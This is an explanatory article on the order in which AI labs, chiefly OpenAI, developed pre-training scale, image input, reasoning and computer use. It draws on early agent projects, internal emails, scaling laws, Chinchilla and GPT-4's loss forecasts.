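# How Frontier AI Labs Ordered Their Capability Steps after Large Language Models

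## The capability steps and the evidence about their order

A large language model is a computer program that continues a document by repeatedly estimating which word (or piece of a word) is likely to come next and adding it. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, launched in 2022, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on these models. Since OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, the leading companies have added abilities in roughly the same order. They trained larger models on more text, then gave them image input, then had them reason at length before answering, and then let them operate a computer. Each of these new kinds of ability is a capability step.

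At least one senior insider now describes the sequence as a plan his lab could already see in 2020. That may be true, but it is hard to check because "order" can mean several different things and much of the testimony dates from after the products came out.

### What each step adds

**Pre-training scale.** Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates it with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which the model has to complete. The model's early guesses are close to random. The training procedure slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make good guesses more likely, and repeats this over millions of sentences. For a leading model, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International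 AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. The result is the base model. Developers shape its behaviour afterwards, partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries things and the training procedure adjusts it towards whatever earns a reward.

Adding scale means using a bigger model, more data and more computation. A small model asked for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler may write fluent sentences but drift off the subject by the second paragraph. A much larger model will usually write a letter the tenant can send, even if nobody trained it specifically on letters to landlords.

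The gains get expensive quickly. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, described a model's intelligence as log-linear in training compute in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a podcast interview from 2025. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) If C is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in the training run, his claim amounts to

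ability ≈ a + b · log₁₀(C)

with a and b constant. Every tenfold increase in C adds the same amount, b. So if one improvement costs ten times the present compute, two cost a hundred times. This is loose talk, since nobody has an agreed unit of intelligence; researchers fit stricter formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute. But the practical consequence McGrew drew from it is clear enough. A big run fills a data centre for months, and the next one has to wait for a new data centre, which takes years. Pre-training is therefore the step that a lab most needs to plan well ahead.

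**Multimodal input.** A multimodal model takes in images, audio or video as well as text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) gives the everyday example of a user who photographs the fridge and pantry and asks what to make for dinner. With a text-only model, the user would have to type out what was in them first.

Engineers sometimes add image input to a finished language model. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers the risks and testing of GPT-4's image input, describes a different procedure, in which the model learned to predict the next word from a dataset containing both text and images. The capability steps are thus kinds of ability that do not correspond to stages of training, and a lab can take two of them in a single training run.

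**Test-time compute** is the computation a model uses when it answers a question, as opposed to when it is trained. McGrew gives the example of multiplying two five-digit numbers, which most adults can do with a pencil and scrap paper but almost nobody can do on the spot. A reasoning model's scrap paper is its chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer, and developers use RL to make those steps productive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model that answers at once suggests a sugar cube, while the reasoning model checks a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against the clues and correctly chooses the coffee bean.

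A model can use more compute at inference by making many attempts at a problem, as well as by producing a longer chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the company's reasoning model o1 solved 74% of the problems in a hard mathematics contest for American school students with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer out of 64 attempts raised the figure to 83%, and ranking 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. These are the company's own measurements, but they separate the effect of inference compute from that of training compute, because o1's parameters stayed the same throughout.

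**Computer use.** A computer-use agent operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI proposed ordering groceries as one use for its agent Operator, as quoted in The Star's *OpenAI unveils 'Operator' agent that handles web tasks* (2025). The agent opens the shop's website and fills the basket, rather than just writing a shopping list, which a chatbot can do.

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes a model that receives a screenshot, works out how many pixels across and down to move the cursor, clicks, and then looks at a new screenshot. Developers had previously built special tools to suit the model, whereas this method lets it use software made for people. Anthropic credited its earlier work on tools and multimodality for this ability. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) likewise describes the model behind Operator as a combination of GPT-4o's vision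 and reasoning trained by RL. An agent that works from screenshots has to be able to read them, so for at least this part of the sequence, labs had little choice but to develop vision first.

### Four different orders

There are four ways to judge whether image input came before reasoning: by when each idea was first published, when the lab started working on it, where the lab's plan put it, and when customers could use it.

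The answers can be years apart. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 with image input in 2022, gave a first outside group access in March 2023 and began the broad release that September. For reasoning, the gap is longer and the starting date less certain. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison connected o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, with the trick of telling a model to "think step by step", which he traced to a paper from May 2022. Those dates suggest that OpenAI spent two years developing a published idea, but McGrew puts the lab's first experiments with test-time compute at about the time of GPT-3, in 2020, and its serious work on reasoning in 2021. He also recalls seeing academic papers and thinking that the researchers had rediscovered something his lab had found long before. If he is right, a paper's publication date shows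 only the latest time at which its idea could have been new, not when a lab began working on it.

An invented example shows how far the four can diverge. In January, a lab writes a planning memo that puts computer use first, because customers will pay for it, then image input, then longer reasoning. But the only researchers free in February are interested in reasoning, so they start there. By May, the agent team has noticed that its agent needs to see the screen to click on things, and work on image input begins. Meanwhile, university groups publish on whatever they can afford to study, and the lab does not publish its reasoning results.

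| Step | Place in the memo | Start of work | First public paper | Product launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image input | second | May, year 1 | August, year 1 | June, year 2 |
| Longer reasoning | third | February, year 1 | November, year 2 | January, year 3 |
| Computer use | first | October, year 1 | March, year 2 | April, year 4 |

Each column gives a different sequence. The lab had no plan to go from seeing to thinking to acting, but an outsider who had only the launch dates would infer one. The lab's managers might well remember such a plan if interviewed in year 5.

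### What the evidence can show

Frontier labs publish little about how they develop their most advanced models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know least about systems that companies use only internally. Any history of the steps therefore relies on scattered evidence of uneven quality. Contemporaneous evidence consists of plans, emails and reports written before anyone knew the outcome. Retrospective evidence consists of insiders' later descriptions of plans. The rest is reconstruction, in which outsiders infer from incomplete evidence what a lab did or intended.

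Public roadmaps are the easiest plans to score because they carry a date and a company's name. But companies also write them for investors, customers, job applicants and rivals. A company can leave out the projects it most wants to protect, word its promises so loosely that almost any product would fulfil them, or present finished work as future work. In its March 2023 announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI released text input and said it was still preparing image input for wider availability. The model behind both had finished training the year before, so the announcement is good evidence that OpenAI planned to release image input but no evidence that it planned to develop it.

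Leaks can reveal work that roadmaps omit. An authentic, dated internal document is among the best evidence available, although it may be one of several proposals that management never adopted. A press report from unnamed sources is weaker, because the journalist is paraphrasing someone who may know only one team's work and may have a reason to talk. Such reports tend to be right that a project exists but vague about what it is. Gwern's bibliography of material on OpenAI includes, among its entries for 2023, Tong and colleagues' "OpenAI Researchers Warned Board of AI Breakthrough ahead of CEO Ouster, Sources Say" and Knight's "These Clues Hint at the True Nature of OpenAI's Shadowy Q✱ Project". The headlines show that something was under way and that reporters were guessing at what it was. The code name "Strawberry" also circulated before OpenAI explained what it stood for. The Decoder's *OpenAI's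 new 'o1' model thinks longer to give smarter answers* identified it with o1 once the company had revealed the details. A code name like this shows that work existed by a certain date, but it rarely establishes what the lab expected the work to achieve.

Court exhibits are especially valuable as evidence of early plans, because a lawsuit can force the release of emails and memos that were never meant to be public. However, lawyers select exhibits to win a case, and the rest of an email thread may matter more than the part they file. The dispute is usually about money, control or broken promises, so research priorities appear only in passing. An email also records only what one person argued for on one day, and the company may have decided otherwise the next day.

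Release records are the most reliable evidence of the order in which products shipped. Companies date their announcements, and outsiders keep their own lists. For example, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in the AI Agent Index hosted by MIT, lists a deployment date and its source. But "release" can mean a test with a few partners, a public beta, a preview for one class of subscriber or general availability, and the order of two labs can change depending on which of these a historian picks. Companies also edit old announcements. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), published that January, now opens with a July note about the product's absorption into ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) includes a later price change. Both companies marked those edits, but an unmarked one would be much harder to catch without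 an archived copy. Release records also leave out work that a lab abandoned or kept for itself.

Insiders' recollections are often the only evidence of the order in which a lab did its work. McGrew's account is the fullest. He says that after GPT-3 it was "fairly obvious internally what the roadmap was": more pre-training, then more multimodality, ending in a model that could use a computer, with experiments on test-time compute just beginning. Some of his other claims are specific enough to test. He dates a project to teach GPT-3 to write code to January 2020, some months before OpenAI published the model. He also says two colleagues worked together on computer use at OpenAI before one went to Anthropic and the other developed Operator.

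Still, he was speaking after all four steps had reached customers. People looking back after a success tend to remember the ideas that worked, and his account of the 2020 roadmap includes no item that failed. He was also arguing that no fundamentally new concept will appear before 2035, and a main support for that claim is that the roadmap was already obvious in 2020. He may be right, but his account is better evidence that people worked on these steps early than that they had settled on the order.

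Outsiders estimate what labs decline to publish, especially the size of training runs. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run. For example, using invented figures, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If utilisation could be anywhere from 30% to 50% and the run could have lasted 60 to 120 days, the estimate ranges from about 1.6 to 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of more than three, even if the number of chips is certain. Honest estimators state these assumptions so that others can replace them. People who repeat the estimate often drop the range, and after a few repetitions readers can mistake it for a figure the lab disclosed. Even an exact figure would not show why the lab chose a run of that size.

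Something therefore counts as a plan here only if the evidence for it was written before the outcome. An email from 2017 qualifies even if a court publishes it years later, but a 2025 interview about 2020 does not. A statement made after training but before launch can show that a lab planned the launch, but not that it planned any earlier step. This rule will miss real plans whose documents are still on a company's servers. Where no early document has surfaced, the plan is unproven, though the lab may still have had one.

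## OpenAI's first plan, 2016 to 2018: games, robots and computer control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015. In June 2016, four of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, published a research plan titled *OpenAI technical goals* (OpenAI, 2016). They wrote it before any of the outcomes were known, so hindsight did not shape it. Nearly all of it is about agents, which are programs that act in an environment to reach a goal.

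The first of OpenAI's four goals was to keep a running measure of how well an agent does what its user wants across games, robotics and language tasks. The other three were to build a robot that could do basic housework, an agent that could carry out complex tasks described in ordinary language, and a single agent that could play a wide variety of games.

The language goal can loosely be read as anticipating ChatGPT, since the founders wanted an agent that would ask for clarification when an instruction was ambiguous. But they wrote that no promising algorithms yet existed for holding a conversation or following complex instructions, and that they expected to invent some. They did not propose training a model on a huge amount of text first. They also did not rank the projects, which separate teams pursued in parallel. The lab's priorities are clearer from what it built next.

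### Universe and World of Bits

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform for training agents on ordinary software. *Universe* (2016) describes an agent that receives the pixels on a screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements through a remote desktop. Any program a person could use became a possible training task, and the agent didn't need access to the program's code. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman dated the idea of an agent trained on pixels, keyboard and mouse to November 2015, before the lab was founded. He was recalling this almost eleven years later, but the release of Universe shows that OpenAI was acting on the idea within about a year of that date.

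The release had roughly a thousand environments, most of them simple browser games. Only about 100 of those games came with a reward, the number that RL trains an agent to increase, because OpenAI had to write software to read the score off the screen. Another 80 environments were small browser tasks called Mini World of Bits, ranging from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in a simulated inbox. OpenAI had also started on a more realistic task in which the agent received the details of a flight and had to search for it on a copy of a booking site.

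Real websites are hard to train an agent on because they change from day to day and provide no reward signal. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) paid crowdworkers to write questions and then demonstrate, with keyboard and mouse, how to answer them on real sites. They recorded the web traffic so that an agent could practise on a fixed copy of each site. Agents that first imitated the demonstrations and then practised by RL completed a range of the tasks.

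OpenAI argued that agents that practised on enough different tasks would pick up knowledge of the world and problem-solving strategies that they could reuse. A program like AlphaGo, which had beaten the world champion at Go, could do nothing else, and each new agent started from scratch, acting at random through tens of millions of trials until something earned a reward. Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that the platform's most important product would be general-purpose algorithms that could learn and reuse knowledge across tasks. Clark (2016), who announced Universe on the lab's behalf in his newsletter, *Import AI*, also thought the strategic contest in AI was moving from static datasets to environments and computation.

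The theory was right about what agents lacked. The knowledge eventually came from a static dataset, though, and a very large one.

### Sutskever's two emails of 2017

The best evidence of what the lab expected next comes from two emails about research progress that Sutskever sent to Musk and Brockman in 2017. OpenAI (2024) published them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post answering Musk's lawsuit. The company chose which emails to release and blacked out some passages, but Sutskever was writing years before the lawsuit and had no reason to tailor his forecasts to it.

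In an email on 12 June, Sutskever reported on computing power, the game Dota 2, the rapid learning of new games, robotics and self-play. Dota 2 is an online battle game between two teams of five, and OpenAI was starting with a simplified one-on-one version. Self-play means training an agent against copies of itself or similar agents. Sutskever titled that part of the email "Self play as a key path to AGI". His argument was roughly this. An agent in a competitive game can win only by outsmarting its opponent. Its opponents improve as it does, so the difficulty always matches its ability. The best strategy can become immensely complicated while the rules stay simple, and nobody has to supply ever harder lessons by hand.

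Language came up only once in that update, in a line about agents learning to develop a language among themselves. Two months earlier, OpenAI researchers had published the experiment that now looks like the first step towards GPT. The update did not name it, though Sutskever may have counted it among the "cool smaller projects" he mentioned at the end.

The email also shows that Sutskever had come to consider computing power more important. In February 2016 he had told Musk that big clusters were worth having but mattered less than ideas. In a message from that September, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman relayed Microsoft's offer of $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. By June 2017 Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. A single Dota experiment was using more than a thousand processor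 cores, and the agent improved when the team added more. In July he asked to increase the lab's stock of GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible.

In its court counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) similarly credited Dota with the discovery that more computation kept improving results, "seemingly without limit". A company's own pleading is weak evidence by itself, but the emails support it. So OpenAI's willingness to spend heavily on scale, one part of its later language-model strategy, came out of its work on Dota.

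Sutskever made bolder forecasts in the email of 12 July. He expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. Within three years, he wrote, robotics should be completely solved, and AI should prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions. There should also be convincing chatbots, though none that could pass the Turing test (in which a judge cannot tell a machine's conversation from a person's). In as little as four years, an overnight experiment might have enough computing power to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. He thought researchers would find that algorithm within another two to four years by experimenting "in a competitive multiagent simulation". His fastest schedule therefore had self-play leading to AGI between 2023 and 2025.

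| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Solve one-against-one Dota 2 | July 2017 | OpenAI's agent beat top players on 11 August 2017 |
| A robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or rotates Chinese balls | December 2017 | Altman was still promising these demonstrations in December 2018; OpenAI showed the cube in October 2019 |
| Robotics completely solved | July 2020 | Still unsolved in 2026 |
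| AI proves a long-standing theorem | July 2020 | AI proofs of open problems began to appear around 2025; which of them qualify is disputable |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | An OpenAI system solved every problem at a university world final in September 2025 |
| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | GPT-3 in June 2020 on a lenient reading, ChatGPT in November 2022 on a stricter one |

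The forecasts for the lab's own projects slipped by the usual amounts, from a month to nearly two years. Sutskever's July list was wrong about relative timing. It gave its four items one deadline rather than an order, but a lab that believed it would have had little reason to favour chatbots over robots. Chatbots arrived first, and robotics is last. Sutskever was right that all four would depend on much more computing power, but he couldn't tell from that which would come first.

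### Why an agent could not learn the web from scratch

Universe's starter agent learned the video game Pong in an hour, at a speed that defeated human players, and OpenAI also got RL to work on several racing games. It was puzzling, then, that RL failed at some browser tasks that look trivial to a person.

The trouble is in how the agent finds its first success. Take an invented task that needs six actions in a row, with 20 choices at each step and only one of them right. The agent gets a reward only if it completes the whole task. An agent that knows nothing picks at random, so its chance of success on any attempt is

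(1/20)⁶ = 1/64,000,000

At ten seconds per attempt, the agent would need about 20 years on average to succeed once. OpenAI designed Universe so that one program could run 20 environments at once, which would cut the average to about a year. The agent learns nothing until that first success, because an attempt with five correct steps gets the same reward as an attempt with none, and so training does not favor it.

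Twenty choices is also an underestimate. Universe's screen measured 1,024 by 768 pixels, or 786,432 in all. A button 100 pixels wide and 40 high covers 4,000 of them, so a random click hits it about once in 200 tries. Hitting six such buttons in the right order would take around 64 trillion attempts, not counting any typing.

Games are easier for an agent to learn because they can reward it early. A racing game, for example, gives points along the way. If the invented task gave a reward after each correct step, the agent could find the first action in about 20 tries, keep it, and look for the second. It would finish after roughly 120 tries instead of 64 million. Self-play also provides early rewards, because a clumsy agent playing an equally clumsy opponent still wins about half the time. A booking site gives no points for a half-completed form and has no opponent to play against.

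Now give the agent a prior, meaning some idea of what to do before it has earned any reward. Suppose the prior picks the right action half the time. Then the chance of completing the task is

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64

and the first success arrives after about 11 minutes. The agent has become ten times better at each step and a million times better at the task, because the advantage multiplies. Once successes come that often, RL can reinforce them. Real tasks are messier than this, since there may be several routes to the goal and a wrong click can often be undone. The arithmetic also shows why long tasks remain hard even with a decent prior: at 12 steps, an agent that is right half the time succeeds once in 4,096 attempts.

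In 2016, the obvious source of a prior was human demonstrations. OpenAI reported that behavioural cloning, in which the agent learns to copy what a person did in the same situation, worked on some of the browser tasks where RL had failed. But a few demonstrations cover only a few situations. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) described failures they saw when RL started from a cloned agent. Some agents pressed "Submit" before they had ticked all the boxes, probably because every demonstration ended with that button while the boxes varied. Others repeatedly ticked and unticked the same box.

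Their own method used demonstrations as a loose guide. From a recording of someone forwarding an email, they derived a workflow: click an email title, click "Forward", type an address, click "Send". The agent then tried random actions that fit the workflow. In the invented task, a workflow that cut 20 choices to four at each step would reduce 64 million attempts to 4,096. Compared with cloning and RL, their method raised success from 43% to 99% on an email task of up to four steps, and from 0% to 84% on a 13-step box-ticking task.

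These are good results on very small problems. Liu and colleagues used pages of 160 by 210 pixels, let the agent read the page's underlying list of elements as well as its pixels, and allowed it to type only words copied from the instruction. On one 12-step task, which required acting on every matching post in a social media feed, neither method succeeded more than 1% of the time. Somebody also had to demonstrate every kind of task. Anyone who reads English can guess what a button marked "Forward" does without a demonstration, and a language model can make much the same guess because its training text includes many examples of people forwarding emails.

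### From Amazon reviews to GPT-1

Sutskever's June update left out an experiment from April 2017. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a neural network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. The network processed each review one byte (roughly one character) at a time and learned to predict the next byte, without labels showing which reviews were favourable.

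If a review begins "I sent it back after two days. The strap", the next word is more likely to be "broke" than "sparkles". A network that tracks the reviewer's mood will therefore predict better, and this network had learned to do so. The researchers found a single unit whose value separated positive from negative text, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. They could also set its value to control the sentiment of the text the network wrote. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019), which borrowed the technique, explains that fixing the unit at +1 makes the text favourable and fixing it at −1 makes the text hostile.

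Radford's group wanted to know whether predicting the next character could teach a network something as abstract as sentiment, and they wrote that the answer was not obvious in advance. They chose reviews because reviews are full of opinions. The work was not the first stage of a plan to build a chatbot, but its result bears directly on what Universe lacked. The network had learned something about people from a fixed set of text, without rewards or random clicking. Radford knew the Universe approach well, since OpenAI credits him with helping to connect environments to it.

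GPT-1 (generative pre-trained transformer) followed in mid-2018, with Radford again as lead author. It used the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published the year before, instead of the older kind of network behind the sentiment neuron. The researchers pre-trained it on books rather than product reviews, then adapted this one model to several language tasks with a modest number of labelled examples for each. OpenAI told the court that GPT-3 took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1.

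OpenAI seems to have changed course slowly, judging by the emails. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk what the lab had to build over the next three years. For software, he described self-play, again, as "a credible path" and cited Dota and AlphaGo as proof. He left the sentiment neuron out of his list of the field's main breakthroughs of the previous five years.

In December 2018, half a year after GPT-1, Altman sent Musk another update. It put Dota first, the robot hand second and language third. Altman reported "fast progress" on language and hoped that in the coming year the lab could generate short stories and build a good dialogue bot. He also hoped that unsupervised learning, which means learning from unlabelled data, would produce models that could do hard things.

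Both men were writing to Musk, a donor who liked public demonstrations and had called the Dota win of August 2017 "the triggering event" for the lab's next step. They may have put games at the top to appeal to him. But OpenAI's published emails contain no announcement of a decision to put language first. Language seems to have grown from a side project into one of the lab's main lines of work because its results kept improving, while the official plan still relied on self-play. In April 2019, OpenAI's game-playing agents beat the reigning Dota world champions, this time in teams of five.

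### Did OpenAI try agents too early?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and co-author of *World of Bits*, told Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 podcast interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the field's years of RL on games were "a misstep" that the early OpenAI shared. He had been suspicious of games at the time and wanted an agent that could do real work on a computer, as an accountant does. But he said his own web project also came too early, and that the team shouldn't have been working on it, because an agent that mashes keys in search of a rare reward will use an enormous amount of computing without making progress. Today's developers build computer-use agents on top of a language model. In his view, the representations that a network acquires in pre-training have to come first.

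He is criticising his own work, which makes him more believable than an insider claiming foresight. Evidence from the time also supports his explanation. OpenAI wrote about the exploration problem on the day it launched Universe, and Liu and colleagues measured it a little over a year later.

His verdict on games is easier to dispute. OpenAI published an RL method called proximal policy optimisation in 2017, used it to train its Dota agents, and later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Dota also gave the lab its early evidence that very large training runs were worthwhile, and practice in running them. Current computer-use products still follow Universe's basic design, in which an agent takes in pixels and outputs mouse and keyboard actions. A lab that had worked only on text from 2016 might have reached GPT-1 sooner, but it would have had to learn some of this elsewhere.

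That reply justifies the projects but not their order. OpenAI reused the methods and the interface only after it had a language model to apply them to, and nobody in 2016 had argued for Universe on the grounds that it would be useful once such a model existed. OpenAI had concluded that agents lacked knowledge of the world, which could have led it to text, but it took this as a reason to build more environments.

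Bob McGrew recalls that the roadmap was obvious inside OpenAI by 2020. The last item on that roadmap, a model that operates a computer, had been an OpenAI project since 2016. Between 2016 and 2020 the lab learned, largely by trying this last step first, how much had to come before it.

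## Pre-training scale, from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5

OpenAI planned larger pre-training more precisely than any other capability step. From 2020 its researchers could measure how a language model's errors fell as the model grew, then extrapolate to predict roughly how well a much bigger model would perform. They relied on this method from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Afterwards OpenAI abandoned one large model, released another under a more modest name than it had intended, and probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than the model before it.

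### Turning model size into a budget

Researchers score a language model by its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The loss is 2.3 if that probability was 10%, 1.6 if it was 20%, and zero if it was 100%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, mostly at OpenAI. They found that the average loss follows a power law, a curve that becomes a straight line on a graph whose axes both count in multiples of ten. For a model with N parameters and as much text as it can use,

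L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. The formula gives a loss of 2.3 for 1.5 billion parameters, the largest size in the study, and 1.6 for 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. The typical probability of the right token therefore rises from one in ten to one in five. The constants are specific to that paper's text and vocabulary, and these figures are an illustration, not a forecast anyone made for GPT-3. Still, a manager with such a formula can estimate how much a bigger model will improve before buying the chips.

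Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss, so a lab didn't need a new design at every size. The loss also followed a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.050, which means that ten times the compute, allocated well, lowers the loss by about 11%. The researchers knew that the trend had to flatten before the loss reached zero, but they saw no sign of this yet.

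The cost of a run takes one more formula. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as many again. With D for the number of training tokens, the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

and for GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens,

C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

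*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, puts the model's training at 3.14 × 10²³ operations, using a parameter count of 174.6 billion rather than the rounded 175 billion. This total excludes the operations that relate tokens to one another, which usually add less than 10%. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about ten years to train the model.

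There is some evidence that OpenAI used the formulas to decide on GPT-3, and not only to explain it afterward. Brown and colleagues credit Kaplan and McCandlish with having "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains", and with using scaling laws to guide the choice of model and data size. That credit was published with the results in May 2020, but OpenAI had already forecast that larger models would do better in the scaling paper it released in January. However, if Bob McGrew is right that a project to teach GPT-3 to write code also began in January, the lab may already have had early results from the model when it published the forecast.

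OpenAI needed forecasts because it could afford to train GPT-3 only once. Brown and colleagues discovered that a bug had stopped their filter from removing benchmark questions from long documents in the training data, particularly books. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they left some benchmarks out of the paper.

### What Chinchilla corrected

A lab with more compute can use it to train a bigger model, to train on more text, or both. For a tenfold increase, Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of it to make the model bigger, with about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens. Other developers did much the same, and by 2021 most of the largest models had been trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

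Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a mistake. Kaplan's group had erred partly by using the same training schedule for every run and treating the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. Training makes large adjustments to the parameters at first and smaller ones towards the end, and the last small adjustments lower the loss. A run scheduled for 130 billion tokens has not had those last adjustments at 30 billion, so its loss at that point is higher than that of a run designed to stop there. This skewed the comparison between adding parameters and adding text. Many of the earlier models also had under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

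Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with learning-rate schedules matched to the length of each training run, and estimated the best balance between parameters and training tokens in three ways. All three gave nearly the same result, that parameters and tokens should increase in about equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should grow a little more than threefold.

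DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6 × N × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
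| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla beat all the others on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. It was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it needed much less compute to run. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute used to train GPT-3 would have been enough to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

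OpenAI had therefore been right in 2020 that more compute would bring a better model, but had used it on the wrong balance of model size and training text. The correction also increased the need for text. A hundredfold increase in compute now called for ten times as much text, up from about 3.5 times under the old advice. Hoffmann and colleagues already warned that further scaling would depend on larger sets of high-quality data.

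### What OpenAI could and could not predict about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best public evidence of planning by scaling law. A run of that size leaves no room for trial and error, so the company built its training system to behave predictably at every size. It then fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

to much smaller models trained in the same way, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, since some of any text is unpredictable. OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data, and made the forecast shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results. GPT-4's final loss landed very close to the curve.

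Loss on internal code means little to a customer, so OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI sorted most of the problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded a forecast for each group before GPT-4 finished training. It published the results for one group, the third easiest, where the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

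The forecasts left out the 15 hardest problems because small models almost never solve them, and a trend can't be extrapolated from near-zero scores. Forecasts would have been most useful for these problems, since solving them would have been a new ability. On some other tasks, earlier models had become worse as they grew. One was Hindsight Neglect, where the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking regardless of its outcome. GPT-4 reversed the trend on that task.

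*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. In a hypothetical case, a model gives the right option a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong option 28%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 35% but a wrong option 40%, so it answers incorrectly. Forecasting the score would require forecasting how the model divides its probability among the wrong answers.

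OpenAI hoped to register forecasts for many abilities before starting future large runs. It made its GPT-4 forecasts during the run, so they are evidence that it could control a run it had already decided on. OpenAI could learn little from them about how people would use the model. It also published less than before, withholding GPT-4's size, data and compute, which outsiders have had to estimate from indirect evidence.

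### Arrakis and Orion

Six weeks after GPT-4's launch, Stanford posted a short talk in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that scaling had driven much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-3 but that this would now change a little. According to the summary in Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), large runs took more time and infrastructure, but he expected improvements elsewhere to keep progress robust. His forecast was public a year and a half before the press began to write about limits to scaling.

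OpenAI was by then working on a model, code-named Arrakis, that was meant to reduce the cost of running ChatGPT rather than to increase capability. According to The Information's *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback* (2023), engineers began the project in late 2022. The company was negotiating a $10 billion deal with Microsoft and wanted to show how quickly it could produce successive models. By the middle of 2023 it had dropped Arrakis. The public learned of it only that October, when Meyer (2023) relayed the news for Fortune in *OpenAI’s winning streak falters with reported failure of ‘Arrakis’ project*.

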